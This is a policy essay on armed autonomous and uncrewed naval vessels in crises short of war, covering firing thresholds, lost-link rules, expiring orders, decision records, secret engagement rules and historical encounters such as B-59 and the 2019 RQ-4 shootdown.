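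A reputation for shooting also carries risks. Gallego warned in his letter to the Secretary of Defense that allies might restrict American access to their bases and airspace if autonomous weapons hurt civilians or friendly forces. He feared that adversaries might trigger such incidents to bring about those restrictions. An opponent may therefore harass a vessel in the hope that it will fire.

### Responses short of force

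The formula compares only two choices, but the vessel can do several things while it holds fire. It can start by warning the cutter, perhaps with a recorded message that nobody is aboard and the vessel needs no help, which would give a would-be rescuer a reason to turn back. The message could also include a frequency for reaching the officer in charge, since a captain who refuses to talk to a machine may be willing to talk to that officer.

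Moving away gains time. Suppose the uncrewed vessel can make 20 knots and heads straight for its controlling ship, with the cutter directly behind it at 24 knots. The cutter then needs 90 minutes to catch up instead of 15. If the controlling ship comes to meet them at 30 knots, it will be only 25 nautical miles away by then, and a helicopter from the ship could arrive sooner. Moving away also shows whether the cutter follows, although a captain may follow to inspect the vessel as well as to attack it. The political drawback is that leaving disputed waters whenever a foreign cutter approaches could look like giving up the claim to be there.

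The vessel should alert a human operator early. An alert sent when the cutter turns towards the vessel gives the operator 15 minutes to look at the pictures and consult a superior, compared with two and a half minutes if it is sent when the cutter is a mile away. Early alerts will include many false ones, and an operator watching twenty vessels may start to ignore them, much as an operator on the Stark silenced a missile alarm that went off too easily.

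In a crisis, jamming the cutter's radar can be more alarming than a warning shot, because a ship often jams an opponent's radar just before it attacks. Yet American policy makes jamming fairly easy to approve. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive exempts autonomous weapons from its special senior review if they use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

If capture seems likely, the vessel can erase its keys, lock its weapons and shut down. This reduces the harm that could result from holding fire. If it cut the harm from losing a vessel with secret equipment from 10 to 2, the firing threshold would rise from 83% to 96%. The vessel could also sink itself, but only before anyone came aboard, because an explosive charge that went off under a boarding party would be lethal force.

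A vessel that has lost its link could signal this to other ships. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) recommended standard signals for uncrewed platforms and ways of indicating that the owner has lost control of one. Under the COLREGs, a ship that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require already shows two red lights, one above the other, at night and two black balls by day. An uncrewed vessel that can still steer itself could not properly use that signal, so navies would need a new one. With a new signal, the cutter's captain would know why nobody was answering, but an attacker would also know that no operator could step in.

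### Letting the other side shoot first

Leys would turn this preference for waiting into a fixed rule for swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate over a network. In a crisis, a swarm would have to take the first hit before firing back, unless waiting would endanger human life. His example is a swarm patrolling a disputed border that detects a missile battery's radar locking on to it. The swarm calculates that a missile would destroy 5–10% of its aircraft. It may evade, but may not fire on the missile or the launcher until the missile has exploded.

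The rule works only if the swarm can continue its mission after losing some of its members. The US military has tested a swarm of about 100 small Perdix drones, and a loss of 5–10% would leave at least 90. Losing machines also puts less pressure on a government to retaliate than losing soldiers does. The strategist Thomas Schelling wrote that soldiers can die "heroically, dramatically", in a way that makes it impossible for the fighting to stop there.

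Leys also sees legal advantages. An actual hit is better evidence of an attack than a classifier's prediction, so the state is less likely to act in mistaken self-defence and has more evidence to show a court. The swarm can match its response to the damage it has suffered instead of to an estimate. Commanders also gain the time between launch and explosion to intervene. He acknowledges that the rule may marginally reduce the swarm's ability to fight, but thinks the benefits far outweigh this.

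The rule fits a lone vessel less well than a swarm, which can take a hit and keep fighting. If a missile sinks the vessel in the cutter example, its owner has lost the whole patrol and nothing remains to fire back. A navy could still choose to lose the vessel, since the threshold calculation suggests that saving one uncrewed vessel rarely justifies firing at a crewed ship.

It may also be unclear whether there has been a first blow. A boarding party that climbs aboard and attaches a towline has not fired at anything, so under a strict version of the rule the vessel could never shoot to prevent a seizure. An explosion under the hull is a blow, but the vessel could not determine whether the cutter, a drifting mine or a third state's submarine had caused it.

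A further objection is that the danger may be over after the first blow. A state may use force in self-defence only if force is still necessary. If the cutter fires one burst, damages an antenna and turns for home, shooting at it would look like punishment. Leys writes of a swarm "retaliating", but a lawful version of the rule would also have to test whether the attack was continuing. The first blow removes much of the doubt about *p*, but it does not make the vessel worth more than the lives of the people who fired on it.

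The exception for human life is necessary, and Leys gives the example of an artillery battery preparing to fire on a populated area. But to apply it, the vessel must predict whether the cutter is about to attack people, and its sensors are again a poor basis for judging intent. The rule therefore works best where no friendly crews are nearby. Close to a convoy, almost any approach could trigger the exception, and a navy would need a person to decide.

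### When orders go out of date

Crews have faced this problem too. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Leys recounts that its officers had been unable to reach their command for two days and thought the Americans were trying to kill them. The temperature on board had reached 45°C. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes, which its officers were authorized to use without asking Moscow. Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, refused to consent because he did not believe the Americans were attacking, and under Soviet procedure his refusal was enough to stop the launch.

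Like the officers of B-59, a cut-off vessel can detect the loss of contact but not its cause. An enemy may have sunk the controlling ship, the ship may have stopped transmitting to avoid detection, or a relay may have failed. Suppose the link fails for harmless reasons on one day in 50, and war breaks out on one day in 1,000 and always cuts the link. A vessel that treated every lost link as a sign of war would then be wrong about 19 times out of 20.

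Orders can also outlast a war. Leys calls this the "Battle of New Orleans" problem, after a battle that British and American troops fought on 8 January 1815, two weeks after negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Ghent. Neither army had heard about the treaty, which was not yet in force because it still needed ratification. Its drafters had expected news to reach ships late too, so they set periods, from 12 days off the coast of North America to 120 days in the most distant waters, after which each side had to return any ship it captured.

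A vessel that doesn't know war has broken out may let an enemy warship pass or fail to defend itself in time, but one that doesn't know about a ceasefire may sink a ship in peacetime and restart the war. Unless the vessel is protecting people, the second mistake is usually much worse, so its instructions should require more restraint when it loses contact with command.

### Telling the vessel whether there is a war

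Leys proposes a "jus ad bellum switch", a signal to an autonomous weapon indicating whether hostilities exist. In his example, a state at war in the South China Sea loses its satellites but can still reach its uncrewed submarines by very low frequency radio, which carries little data but enough for the signal. If the signal indicates that the war continues, a submarine that finds an enemy destroyer may torpedo it under the ordinary laws of war. If it indicates that the war has ended, the submarine may fire only if the destroyer poses a threat immediate enough to meet the Caroline test.

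The message could be a single bit. It would need a code to prove who sent it and a time stamp to stop an enemy from replaying an old one. Even at 50 bits per second, one bit with a 128-bit authentication code would take less than three seconds to send. Remote control would need a far better link, because the operator needs live data from the vessel's sensors.

Leys also wants the vessel to be able to report an attack to its commanders. The very low frequency link in his example could not easily carry that report, because transmitters at these frequencies need enormous antennas. A small vessel could receive signals on it but would have to reply through another channel.

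It may be harder to decide what information the signal should carry. One bit can distinguish war from peace, but governments may be fighting in one sea and not another, or may have agreed to a truce that covers only some of their forces. In the cutter example, where there is no war, the useful message might be that the cutter's government has agreed to tow a disabled craft to port, or that its coast guard has begun an exercise nearby. A navy could prepare a short list of numbered messages for such cases, but the vessel could not act on anything the list left out.

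An opponent who broke the code could stop the vessel from attacking by sending a false signal that the war had ended. Leys replies that a military unable to secure basic communications is unlikely to win anyway, and he compares sending the signal to sending nuclear launch orders to submarines. The comparison is reasonable for the transmission, but an opponent is much more likely to capture an uncrewed vessel than a nuclear submarine. Each vessel would therefore need its own key, so that capturing one did not expose the rest.

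### Orders that expire

If no signal gets through, Leys would use a timer. In his example, a state sends an autonomous submarine into a shipping lane to hunt enemy warships, then loses contact with it. If a preset time, such as 72 hours, passes without confirmation that the war is continuing, the submarine returns to its pre-war setting. It stays on alert and may still fire in self-defence under the Caroline test, but it stops looking for targets.

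With a 72-hour timer, if contact fails just after a confirmation and a ceasefire begins an hour later, the submarine may go on hunting for another 71 hours. If it meets one enemy warship a day, it could make three attacks after the ceasefire. A 12-hour timer would reduce this danger, but an enemy could then stop the submarine's attacks by jamming its link for half a day. Leys accepts that a timer may stop a weapon from firing when an attack would be lawful and useful. He prefers that mistake to the illegal attacks a weapon without a timer might make.

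Limits on time have support outside the debate about crises. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross recommends limiting how long, where and on what scale armed forces use autonomous weapons. A draft text under discussion in a UN expert group would also confine such weapons to a defined perimeter. Both proposals concern the law that applies during armed conflict, so they do not settle what a vessel may do before one begins.

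Leys's timer helps much less in the cutter example. It would end an outdated hunt for enemy warships, but a vessel in a crisis is already in its defensive setting. The hardest decision in that setting is whether an attack is imminent, and the vessel would still have to make it when it can no longer contact command.

A navy could address this by letting permissions expire at different times. Permission to fire on a ship that only seems hostile could end as soon as the link failed, while permission to return fire in defence of people could last for the whole patrol. Bell similarly would allow limited autonomous responses without communications only under strict conditions that people have programmed in advance. The cut-off vessel in the cutter example would then warn, move away and, if necessary, let the cutter take it.

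### Keeping a record of the decision

Leys's last safeguard is an "orange box" rule, named after the colour of aircraft flight recorders. Before an autonomous weapon fires in anticipatory self-defence, it must preserve its data on the decision and send as much as possible to a friendly system. Investigators could then check whether someone had deceived its sensors. Leys admits that they might not fully understand how the AI reached its decision, and assumes only that the data would help somewhat.

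He also expects the records to help against hacking. Engineers could study an attempted attack and protect other weapons from it. Nearby weapons could identify a hacked one by comparing what it transmitted with what they observed, even if it reported that all was well. The Stuxnet computer worm used this kind of false report, making the plant's monitors show normal operation while it damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. A government could also use the data to show that it had lost control of the weapon that fired first.

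If a vessel must transmit its data before it fires, one that has lost its link cannot fire without breaking the rule. Some navies might welcome that result. Others could let the vessel store the data in a capsule that floats free if the vessel sinks, as many merchant ships do with their voyage recorders, although the other side might find the capsule first.

The record should include the orders in force, the time of the last contact, the vessel's sensor data and every warning it gave. It should also cover the times when the vessel held fire. These will be far more common than shots, and they would give engineers some of the real examples they now lack of approaches that were alarming but harmless.

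### What US policy says about a lost link

The Pentagon's rules on lost communications became less explicit in 2023. The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 explicitly required designers to ensure that, if communications failed or deteriorated, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

The 2023 directive has no equivalent sentence. But a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing its link would still count as autonomous and might need a senior review. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. A cut-off vessel can't get that input, so it would have to stop at those limits. The directive does not require it to hold fire within those limits just because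 the link has failed.

The directive's definition of "failure" lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing as possible causes. Under the directive, designers should reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, but this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The directive therefore does not make holding fire the default when an uncrewed vessel is unsure, although a commander may order it to do so.

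The 2023 version also gave uncrewed vessels a new exemption from senior approval. Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The 2012 exemption for supervised defensive weapons covered only crewed platforms and installations. The 2023 version extends it to weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against "materiel targets". The exemption for crewed ships applies only to urgent or massed attacks, but the wording for uncrewed vessels doesn't include that limit. Exempt weapons still have to go through testing and legal review.

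It is unclear how this exemption would apply to the cutter, which is equipment but has 60 people aboard. The 2012 exemption expressly ruled out selecting humans as targets, while the 2023 text relies on the word "materiel", as defined in the Pentagon's dictionary. The exemption also requires an operator who can stop the attack. A vessel designed for such supervision loses it when the link fails, and the directive does not specify whether the weapon must then shut down.

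### If the controlling ship is lost

After the US Navy first deployed an uncrewed surface vessel with a carrier strike group, Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* asked in November 2026 what would happen to such craft if an enemy sank the ship controlling them. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, had raised the related problem of distance in Venice the month before. Uncrewed systems may have proved themselves on land in Ukraine, but in the Pacific they might have to cross 5,000 nautical miles, which takes more than ten days at 20 knots. The Navy's public answer on who would take over remains unclear.

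A backup communications path, such as the one Leidos advertises for Seahawk, helps only if someone is still at the other end. A navy could give each vessel a ranked list of ships and shore stations that may take command, with a code for each. The new commander would need the vessel's recent recordings as well as its controls, because an officer who took over with the cutter a mile away would otherwise know nothing about the previous 12 minutes. The list would also have to prevent two ships from giving orders at once, for example if the original controller had only lost its antenna and later regained contact.

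Until someone on the list made contact, the vessel would have to follow its instructions for a lost link. If an enemy had sunk the controlling ship, those instructions would keep the vessel under peacetime rules during the first hours of a war, when its weapons might be most useful. A government could avoid this by letting the vessel attack automatically when it lost contact with its controller. But the vessel cannot tell whether the ship has sunk or an antenna has broken, so a radio fault could start a war.

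## What happens when the other side does not know the rules?

The captain of a cutter that meets an uncrewed armed vessel must decide how close to go without having seen the vessel's instructions. In *Caught in the Undertow*, a study of uncrewed craft in disputes short of war, Baker (2025) warns that encounters may escalate unexpectedly if one side misjudges what the other is willing to do. That mistake is easy to make when a setting in a computer file determines what the vessel will do.

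### Why states keep their rules secret

A navy that published its rules would show opponents how far they could safely go. If a vessel is not allowed to fire until a ship comes within half a nautical mile, an attacker can prepare its shot from a mile away. If the vessel must take a hit before firing back, the attacker can shoot first without being fired on. Published rules are also politically harder to change during a crisis, and allies or voters may find them too harsh or too weak.

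Some governments also want their opponents to be unsure. In a 1954 article John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, proposed not letting an enemy know in advance when, where and how the United States would respond to aggression. Schelling recalls this article in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book on deterrence. The US military still has a policy of not discussing whether a particular ship carries nuclear weapons, according to Thomas Shugart's 2024 CNAS report, *Autonomy and International Stability*.

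Encoding the rules in software gives navies another reason to keep them secret. An order to "use force in self-defence" reveals little, but an encoded rule contains thresholds, waiting times and a list of the sensors it relies on. An opponent who obtained the 99% threshold and the classifier could test attacks on a copy of the classifier until one scored only 98%.

### What an outsider can check

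A rival can observe things like an uncrewed craft's position, speed, markings, lights and broadcasts, and sometimes whether it is armed. According to CNAS, a rival probably cannot verify who owns the craft or whether it is autonomous or remotely controlled. Nor can it probably verify the craft's last-resort rules, such as whether it will use lethal force if another ship merely comes too close. Remote control does not make these rules visible, because operators may have learned them in training.

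An inspection would help little even if the navy that owns the vessel allowed one. The difference between remote control and autonomy lies mostly in the software, so the same hull could be remotely operated one week and autonomous the next. The navy could load a different version after the inspectors left, or change a threshold over the vessel's communications link during an encounter. If the decision depends on a trained classifier, inspectors could not tell what the vessel would do even by examining the version in use, because engineers learn how a classifier behaves mainly by testing it.

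Navies keep the rules for crewed ships secret too, but a captain can guess a good deal about another captain. Both probably want to survive, bring their crews home and avoid starting a war without orders, and both may face a court martial for a wrongful shot. The cutter's captain could see whether sailors were at the guns and hear whether the voice on the radio was angry or bored. Sailors also pass on ships' reputations. Crews on other American ships had nicknamed the USS Vincennes "Robo Cruiser" before it shot down the Iranian airliner, because they thought it was too aggressive.

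An uncrewed vessel gives the captain few of these clues. Its gun may point at the cutter only because the software tracks every contact, and a recorded warning sounds the same whether another recording or a shot comes next. The software may wait longer before firing than any human captain would, or fire much sooner. The captain may not even know who owns the vessel. After a Chinese destroyer met a small American drone boat in June 2026, TWZ pointed out that a flag or a painted name on such a boat does not prove who owns it.

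### The cutter captain's choice

Suppose seizing the vessel gains the cutter's captain 1 and coming under fire costs 50. Assume also that the seizure succeeds whenever the vessel holds its fire. If *q* is the chance of fire as the captain sees it, the expected value of approaching is:

(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 50 = 1 − 51*q*

The captain should therefore approach if *q* is below 1 in 51, or about 2%.

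The captain will estimate *q* from how similar vessels have behaved. In a hypothetical case, the captain initially believes there is a 20% chance that the rival navy has set all its vessels to fire on half of close approaches, and an 80% chance that it has set them never to fire. Other ships then approach these vessels, and the vessels don't fire.

| Approaches so far without a shot | Belief that the vessels are set to fire | Believed chance of fire | Value of approaching |
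|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | −4.1 |
| 1 | 11% | 5.6% | −1.8 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9% | −0.5 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.5% | +0.2 |

After three approaches that drew no fire, the captain decides to approach. But suppose this vessel fires on half of close approaches, because it carries secret equipment or its commander lowered the firing threshold that morning. The captain thinks the chance of fire is 1.5% when it is 50%, and the true value of approaching is −24.5. A shot would surprise the cutter's captain and government, and probably most of the rival navy.

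The captain learned so quickly by assuming that all the vessels had the same settings, which is reasonable because a navy can copy one program to its whole fleet. Captains of crewed ships differ, so three uneventful encounters with crewed ships would reveal less about how a fourth would act. A navy that wants one uncrewed vessel to fire sooner than the rest has good reason to make that vessel look different or have it issue warnings earlier.

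Better information would not always prevent a clash. If captains knew that one vessel in 100 was certain to fire, but not which one, they would put the chance at 1% and keep approaching. If they gained 1 from each seizure and lost 50 from a shooting, they could expect a total gain of 49 over 100 approaches, from 99 seizures and one shooting. Their government might lose far more than 50 if the shooting started a war, so it may need to forbid approaches that its captains would reasonably choose to make.

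Restraint also makes it harder for the uncrewed vessel to identify attacks. As captains grow bolder, more of them will approach fast and ignore hails without intending violence. In the earlier crisis example, such behaviour cut the chance that an alarm meant an attack from 71% to 20%. If the navy has not updated the vessel's software to account for this change, the software will overestimate the danger from the cutter, and the cutter's captain will underestimate the danger from the vessel.

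*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a similar problem on a larger scale, which is how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A reputation for restraint makes such assurances more credible, but they reassure less if a state's intentions can change, for instance under new leaders. Assurances about an uncrewed vessel have the same weakness, because its operator can change its settings with a single upload that outsiders cannot see.

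### What sending an uncrewed vessel signals

The captain may also draw conclusions from the navy's choice to send a vessel without a crew. In an interview with Laird (2023), *A Different Slant on Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, the naval historian Richard Dunley suggests that uncrewed vessels can deter by watching an area, since a state may behave better if it expects others to see what it does. But he thinks a state has to send a crewed warship, which carries more symbolic weight, to show that it is willing to escalate. Dunley (2024), in *Small Mobile Pieces of National Sovereignty?*, adds that the differences between crewed and uncrewed platforms affect diplomacy and how conflicts escalate.

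If Dunley is right, the cutter's captain may take the empty vessel as a sign that its owner does not care much about these waters, and lower *q* further. But the lack of a crew is weak evidence about the vessel's rules. A navy may send an uncrewed vessel because it wants to avoid a fight, or because it expects one and does not want to lose sailors.

The common expectation that uncrewed ships will calm crises, because losing one kills no one, holds only if both vessels are uncrewed. War on the Rocks' *Freedom of Navigation Operations* recommends uncrewed ships for patrols that challenge other states' claims at sea. A collision between two of them would damage only "metal and electronics", and people react less strongly to losing a machine. A shot at the cutter, however, would endanger 60 people.

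Panter, a former US Navy officer who was then a doctoral student in political science, raises a more general objection in *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context* (2023). Panter thinks the belief that uncrewed vessels are safe could itself make them dangerous. A navy that expects no reaction may send them closer to a rival's coast or defences, and the rival may conclude that an attack is coming. Economists call this kind of risk-taking moral hazard, and insurance can encourage it in the same way.

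His second argument concerns bargaining. A state can make a threat credible by "tying its hands", or giving up its ability to back down. Sending a vessel that nobody can recall would do this. If a state sent one to run a blockade, the other side would have to let it pass or fire first. The owner of a remotely operated vessel could still back down, but an opponent may be unable to tell the two kinds of vessel apart. The owner might therefore pretend that it could not recall a vessel while secretly keeping control. An opponent that had once caught a navy bluffing might then ignore a real warning.

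Panter also describes a paradox about intent. The more autonomous a vessel is, the easier it is to attribute its behaviour to its programming, but the harder it is to know whether anyone intended what it did in a particular case. If the owner says a shot was a mistake, the other government has to decide whether to believe it. The cutter's captain could also claim a mistake after ramming a vessel that looked empty but had a few technicians below deck. Panter expected such small crews to be common for years. Baker cites an August 2025 news report that the US Navy was moving away from optionally crewed vessels, which should reduce this risk for American craft.

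Panter thinks the most serious danger in losing one vessel is the effect on the rest of the fleet. Uncrewed vessels will often serve as a navy's distant sensors, and an enemy planning a war would want to blind the navy first. So if the cutter's captain towed away a single scout, the owner might mistake this for the start of a larger attack.

These arguments draw on theories of bargaining, nuclear escalation and cyber conflict. Panter acknowledges that in 2023 there was too little experience with uncrewed vessels for evidence-based answers. The moral hazard argument seems the strongest, because it depends only on navies taking more risks with machines than with sailors, and being able to do so is a main reason to buy uncrewed vessels.

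### A threat that nobody has heard

A threat deters only people who know about it. Schelling writes that it cannot work on an opponent who "cannot hear you, or cannot understand you, or cannot control himself". In the captain's calculation, the decision depends only on how likely the captain believes the vessel is to fire. A vessel that would certainly fire at half a nautical mile does not deter a captain who puts the chance at 1.5%, so its owner risks killing the cutter's crew without gaining any deterrence.

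Schelling also explains why automatic weapons might deter well. A state can benefit from giving up its own freedom to choose, because its opponent then has the "last clear chance" to avoid a clash. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried this by warning an American visitor that if the United States sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Software really can respond automatically, but this can deter the cutter's captain only if the captain knows that it will.

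The captain must also believe the threat, and threatening to kill coast guards to save a machine sounds like a bluff. Schelling mentions that a threat to machine-gun rioters who touch a tank would be too drastic to be convincing, so a mildly electric bumper protects the tank instead. Water jets that start whenever someone tries to board might likewise protect an uncrewed vessel better than a gun nobody expects it to use.

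The case against publishing the rules is that an opponent could exploit them. If a navy announces that its vessels will fire on any ship within 500 yards, a rival can keep a ship 510 yards away for weeks and block a vessel's path. It can then send a fishing boat to 490 yards. If the vessel holds fire, nobody will believe the announcement again, and if it fires, the navy will have killed fishermen. The rival can also advance in steps too small to justify a shot, which strategists call salami tactics. Schelling observes that deterrence usually fails because someone thought they saw a loophole.

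A vague announcement has fewer loopholes but is less informative. The Washington Institute reports that in September 2022, during a dispute over American uncrewed craft, Iran's top general warned that Iranian naval vessels had orders not to "tolerate" foreign ones in their path. Other navies learned that Iran might act, but not whether it would tow such a vessel away, ram it or shoot at it.

The risk of exploitation is a good reason to keep the exact threshold for lethal force secret, but a much weaker reason to hide the earlier steps. If captains knew that the vessel was armed and would warn any ship within 2 nautical miles, most could avoid a confrontation, and an attacker would learn little. A navy could announce this much without waiting for an agreement.

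### Probing

An opponent can also learn the rules by provoking an uncrewed craft and watching how it reacts, which CNAS calls "stimulative intelligence." The reaction can reveal the programming of an autonomous craft or the training of a remote operator. American aircraft used the same method during the Cold War, flying along Soviet borders to make air-defence crews switch on their radars. Soviet fighters shot some of them down.

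The cutter's captain could find the distance at which the vessel gives its first warning. If that distance is between 0 and 4 nautical miles, the captain can approach to 2 miles, see whether a warning comes, and then test the middle of the remaining range. Six approaches would narrow the range to a sixteenth of a nautical mile, or about 115 metres. The distance at which the vessel fires is more dangerous to test, so an opponent might send an uncrewed boat. But the vessel may have different rules for boats without people, in which case the result would not apply to the cutter.

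Probing works better against software than against crews, because what the other side learns from one vessel applies to every vessel with the same program until the owner changes that program. The owner could vary the reactions at random, but this would also make the vessels less predictable for captains who only want to stay out of trouble.

A probe can look just like the start of an attack, so the vessel may fire on a captain who meant to turn away. If the navy instead sets the software to treat repeated approaches as probes, the vessel may fail to respond to a real attack. The crew of the USS Stark had similarly grown used to Iraqi flights before an Iraqi jet attacked the ship in 1987.

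### The submarine B-59

The encounter between American warships and the Soviet submarine B-59 in October 1962 shows how dangerous secret rules can be even when people are in charge. According to Leys, the Americans did not know that the submarine carried nuclear torpedoes or that its officers had the authority to use them. The torpedoes therefore could not deter the Americans from harassing the submarine, and only made the consequences of a mistake far worse.

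The two sides also understood the practice depth charges differently. The Americans meant them as a signal to surface. Washington had described the signal to the Soviet government a few days earlier, but Soviet submarine captains later said nobody had told them about it.

Historians dispute how close B-59 came to firing. Leys takes many of the details from a 2005 article by the historian Svetlana Savranskaya, but he cites a 2017 newspaper report for the claims that the officers had advance authority to fire and that Vasili Arkhipov's refusal was enough to stop a launch. Veterans disagreed about the orders. Some remembered that only Moscow could permit a nuclear shot, while others recalled an admiral giving spoken permission to fire if the Americans damaged the submarine. The best-known account of the captain ordering his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo comes from Vadim Orlov, an intelligence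 officer on board, but other submariners have doubted it.

The case only partly supports keeping people in charge. Arkhipov worked out that the Americans were not attacking, and a program with a rule about nearby explosions might not have. But heat, exhaustion and fear, which do not affect software, had helped create the danger. A navy could also program a vessel never to treat small explosions as an attack, although an opponent who learned this could exploit it.

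### Two defensive machines

Two uncrewed vessels can start a fight even if neither has orders to attack. In an invented example, vessels A and B belong to rival navies and meet in a crisis. A's rules require it to use fire-control radar to examine any contact it cannot identify. B's rules treat a radar lock lasting ten seconds as hostile intent. Both rules have some basis in existing practice, since Cole and colleagues list radar illumination as a test and as a possible sign of attack.

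1. At 0 seconds, A detects B 8 nautical miles away. B is not broadcasting its identity, so A hails it by radio.
2. At 30 seconds, A has no reply, because B's software cannot answer hails. A locks its fire-control radar on B to measure its size and movement.
3. At 32 seconds, B detects the lock.
4. At 42 seconds, the lock is still there, so B fires a missile at A.
5. At 45 seconds, A detects the launch, which is a hostile act under its rules. It fires back two seconds later.
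6. At 90 seconds, B's missile, which flies at 600 knots, hits A. Five seconds later A's missile hits B.

An operator supervising B would have had ten seconds to notice the lock, understand it and stop the shot. Afterwards, each navy can publish a genuine recording that seems to prove its case. A's recording shows a missile launch against a vessel that had only used its radar, and B's shows that A aimed a weapon radar at it first.

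Neither vessel malfunctioned. CNAS distinguishes accidental escalation, which comes from an accident or unplanned incident, from inadvertent escalation, in which a planned action has an effect nobody anticipated. Its example of inadvertent escalation is Germany's march through Belgium in 1914, which brought Britain into the war. The exchange between A and B is closer to this kind, because officers on both sides deliberately approved the rules. Ordinary testing could therefore miss the problem, because each navy could prove that its own vessel followed its rules perfectly and still be unable to predict the exchange without the other navy's rules.

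Crews have held their fire when they believed a radar had locked on to their ship. In January 2013, Japan accused a Chinese frigate of locking fire-control radar on the Japanese destroyer Yudachi from about 3 kilometres away. China denied it, and neither ship fired. But a navy cannot simply program its uncrewed vessels to ignore radar locks, because the Iraqi fighter that attacked the USS Stark in 1987 had locked its radar on the ship about five minutes earlier.

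The chain of events is easiest to break at B's first shot. If B had been required to wait for a missile launch or ask a person before firing, A's fire-control radar would have done no harm. B might then be lost in a real attack, but no lives would be at stake. A could also have used a camera first and kept the radar off until it had another reason to suspect B.

### Is the flash crash a good comparison?

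On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and partly recovered within minutes. Leys describes how competing trading algorithms set off this "flash crash", which wiped about 10% off the Dow Jones index. He fears that two countries' autonomous weapons could fall into a similar loop. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how automated retaliation could cause such an incident "with missiles instead of stocks". *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which national leaders write stricter defence policies directly into their drone fleets to look tough. One border violation then triggers an automated response that crosses a deeper boundary, and so on.

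These scenarios are all imagined. As of 2020, Leys knew of no real case between weapons. Cazalet (2026) reports in *The first USV duel* that a Ukrainian and a Russian uncrewed boat have since fought each other in the Black Sea, but their countries were already at war.

The comparison holds in one respect, because traders also hide their algorithms from competitors, so nobody can test in advance how all the algorithms will behave together. Leys adds that AI systems may find strategies their makers did not expect. He cites AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go only by playing against itself and made moves that experts had never seen.

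But ships are much slower than trading programs. The cutter takes 15 minutes to arrive, which is long enough for an operator to step in if the link works. A vessel with eight missiles can also fire only eight times, while algorithms can trade thousands of times a second. The comparison fits missile exchanges, such as the 95 seconds between A and B, much better than it fits the approach of a ship.

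Navies also keep more control over weapons than traders kept over their algorithms. In April 2026 Defense One quoted the US Navy's Rear Admiral Derek Trinque as saying that commanding officers would remain accountable for all their systems, including uncrewed ones. He also said that stopping a blockade runner required a crewed vessel. His remarks leave open whether a person must approve each shot, and a commander can be accountable for a weapon that fires too quickly to stop.

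Financial markets have safeguards that rival navies lack. In 2010 an automatic five-second pause in futures trading was enough to stop the fall in the main futures contract, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Rival navies have no shared system that could pause their weapons, and they cannot reverse a missile hit.

A slow pace alone does not prevent escalation. Leys also mentions two booksellers' programs that drove the price of a textbook about flies up to $23.7 million on Amazon. About once a day, one program set its price just below the other's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first's. The price kept climbing because nobody was watching. Rival navies could get into a similar loop if each responded to every incident by making its vessels a little quicker to fire. Officers would have weeks to notice, but each change might look reasonable,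 and neither side would see the other's settings.

Once A and B have sunk each other, people decide whether the fighting continues. CNAS notes that few major wars have grown out of accidental clashes, but sees several reasons the risk between the United States and China may be higher. Each country is likely to believe the other was in the wrong place, and the two militaries have often left their emergency communication links unused. Missile warfare at sea also favours whichever side strikes first, so a commander who has just lost a vessel may feel unable to wait for an explanation.

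## What have real encounters with uncrewed craft shown?

States have seized, rammed or shot down one another's uncrewed craft several times outside wartime, and none of the losses described here started a war. These cases suggest that governments can usually tolerate losing a machine. They are much weaker evidence of how an armed uncrewed vessel would behave, because nearly all the craft were unarmed and none had to decide whether to shoot.

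### China takes an underwater glider, 2016

On 15 December 2016, the USNS Bowditch, an American survey ship with a civilian crew, was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. The gliders collected data such as water temperature and salinity. A Chinese navy ship that had been following the Bowditch launched a small boat, and its sailors took one of the gliders.

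The two crews could see each other. The Americans radioed to ask for the glider back, and the Chinese crew acknowledged the call but sailed away with it. China's defence ministry later said its sailors had removed an unidentified device to protect passing ships. That explanation is hard to believe, since the glider's owners were about 500 yards away and asking for it.

The American crew protested but did not use force. It is unclear what rules the Chinese crew had, or whether Beijing had ordered the seizure. China returned the glider five days later. It was worth about $150,000, and the Pentagon said its technology was unclassified, so the United States had little reason to risk a fight over it.

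### Iran shoots down a surveillance drone, 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a force separate from the regular military, shot down an American RQ-4 with a missile near the Strait of Hormuz. The RQ-4 is a remotely supervised surveillance aircraft with a wingspan similar to an airliner's, and this one cost well over $100 million.

The United States and Iran disagreed about where the drone had been, and therefore about who had broken the law. Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace, which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast. The United States put it 34 kilometres (about 18 nautical miles) from the nearest Iranian coast, or about 6 nautical miles outside that limit. Each government published its own map.

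Iran said it had sent warnings before firing. A Guards commander also said Iran had chosen not to shoot at an American patrol aircraft flying nearby with about 35 people on board. President Trump later called this a wise decision. If the commander's account is accurate, it is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that a state treated crewed and uncrewed craft differently, because the same commanders could have fired on either aircraft.

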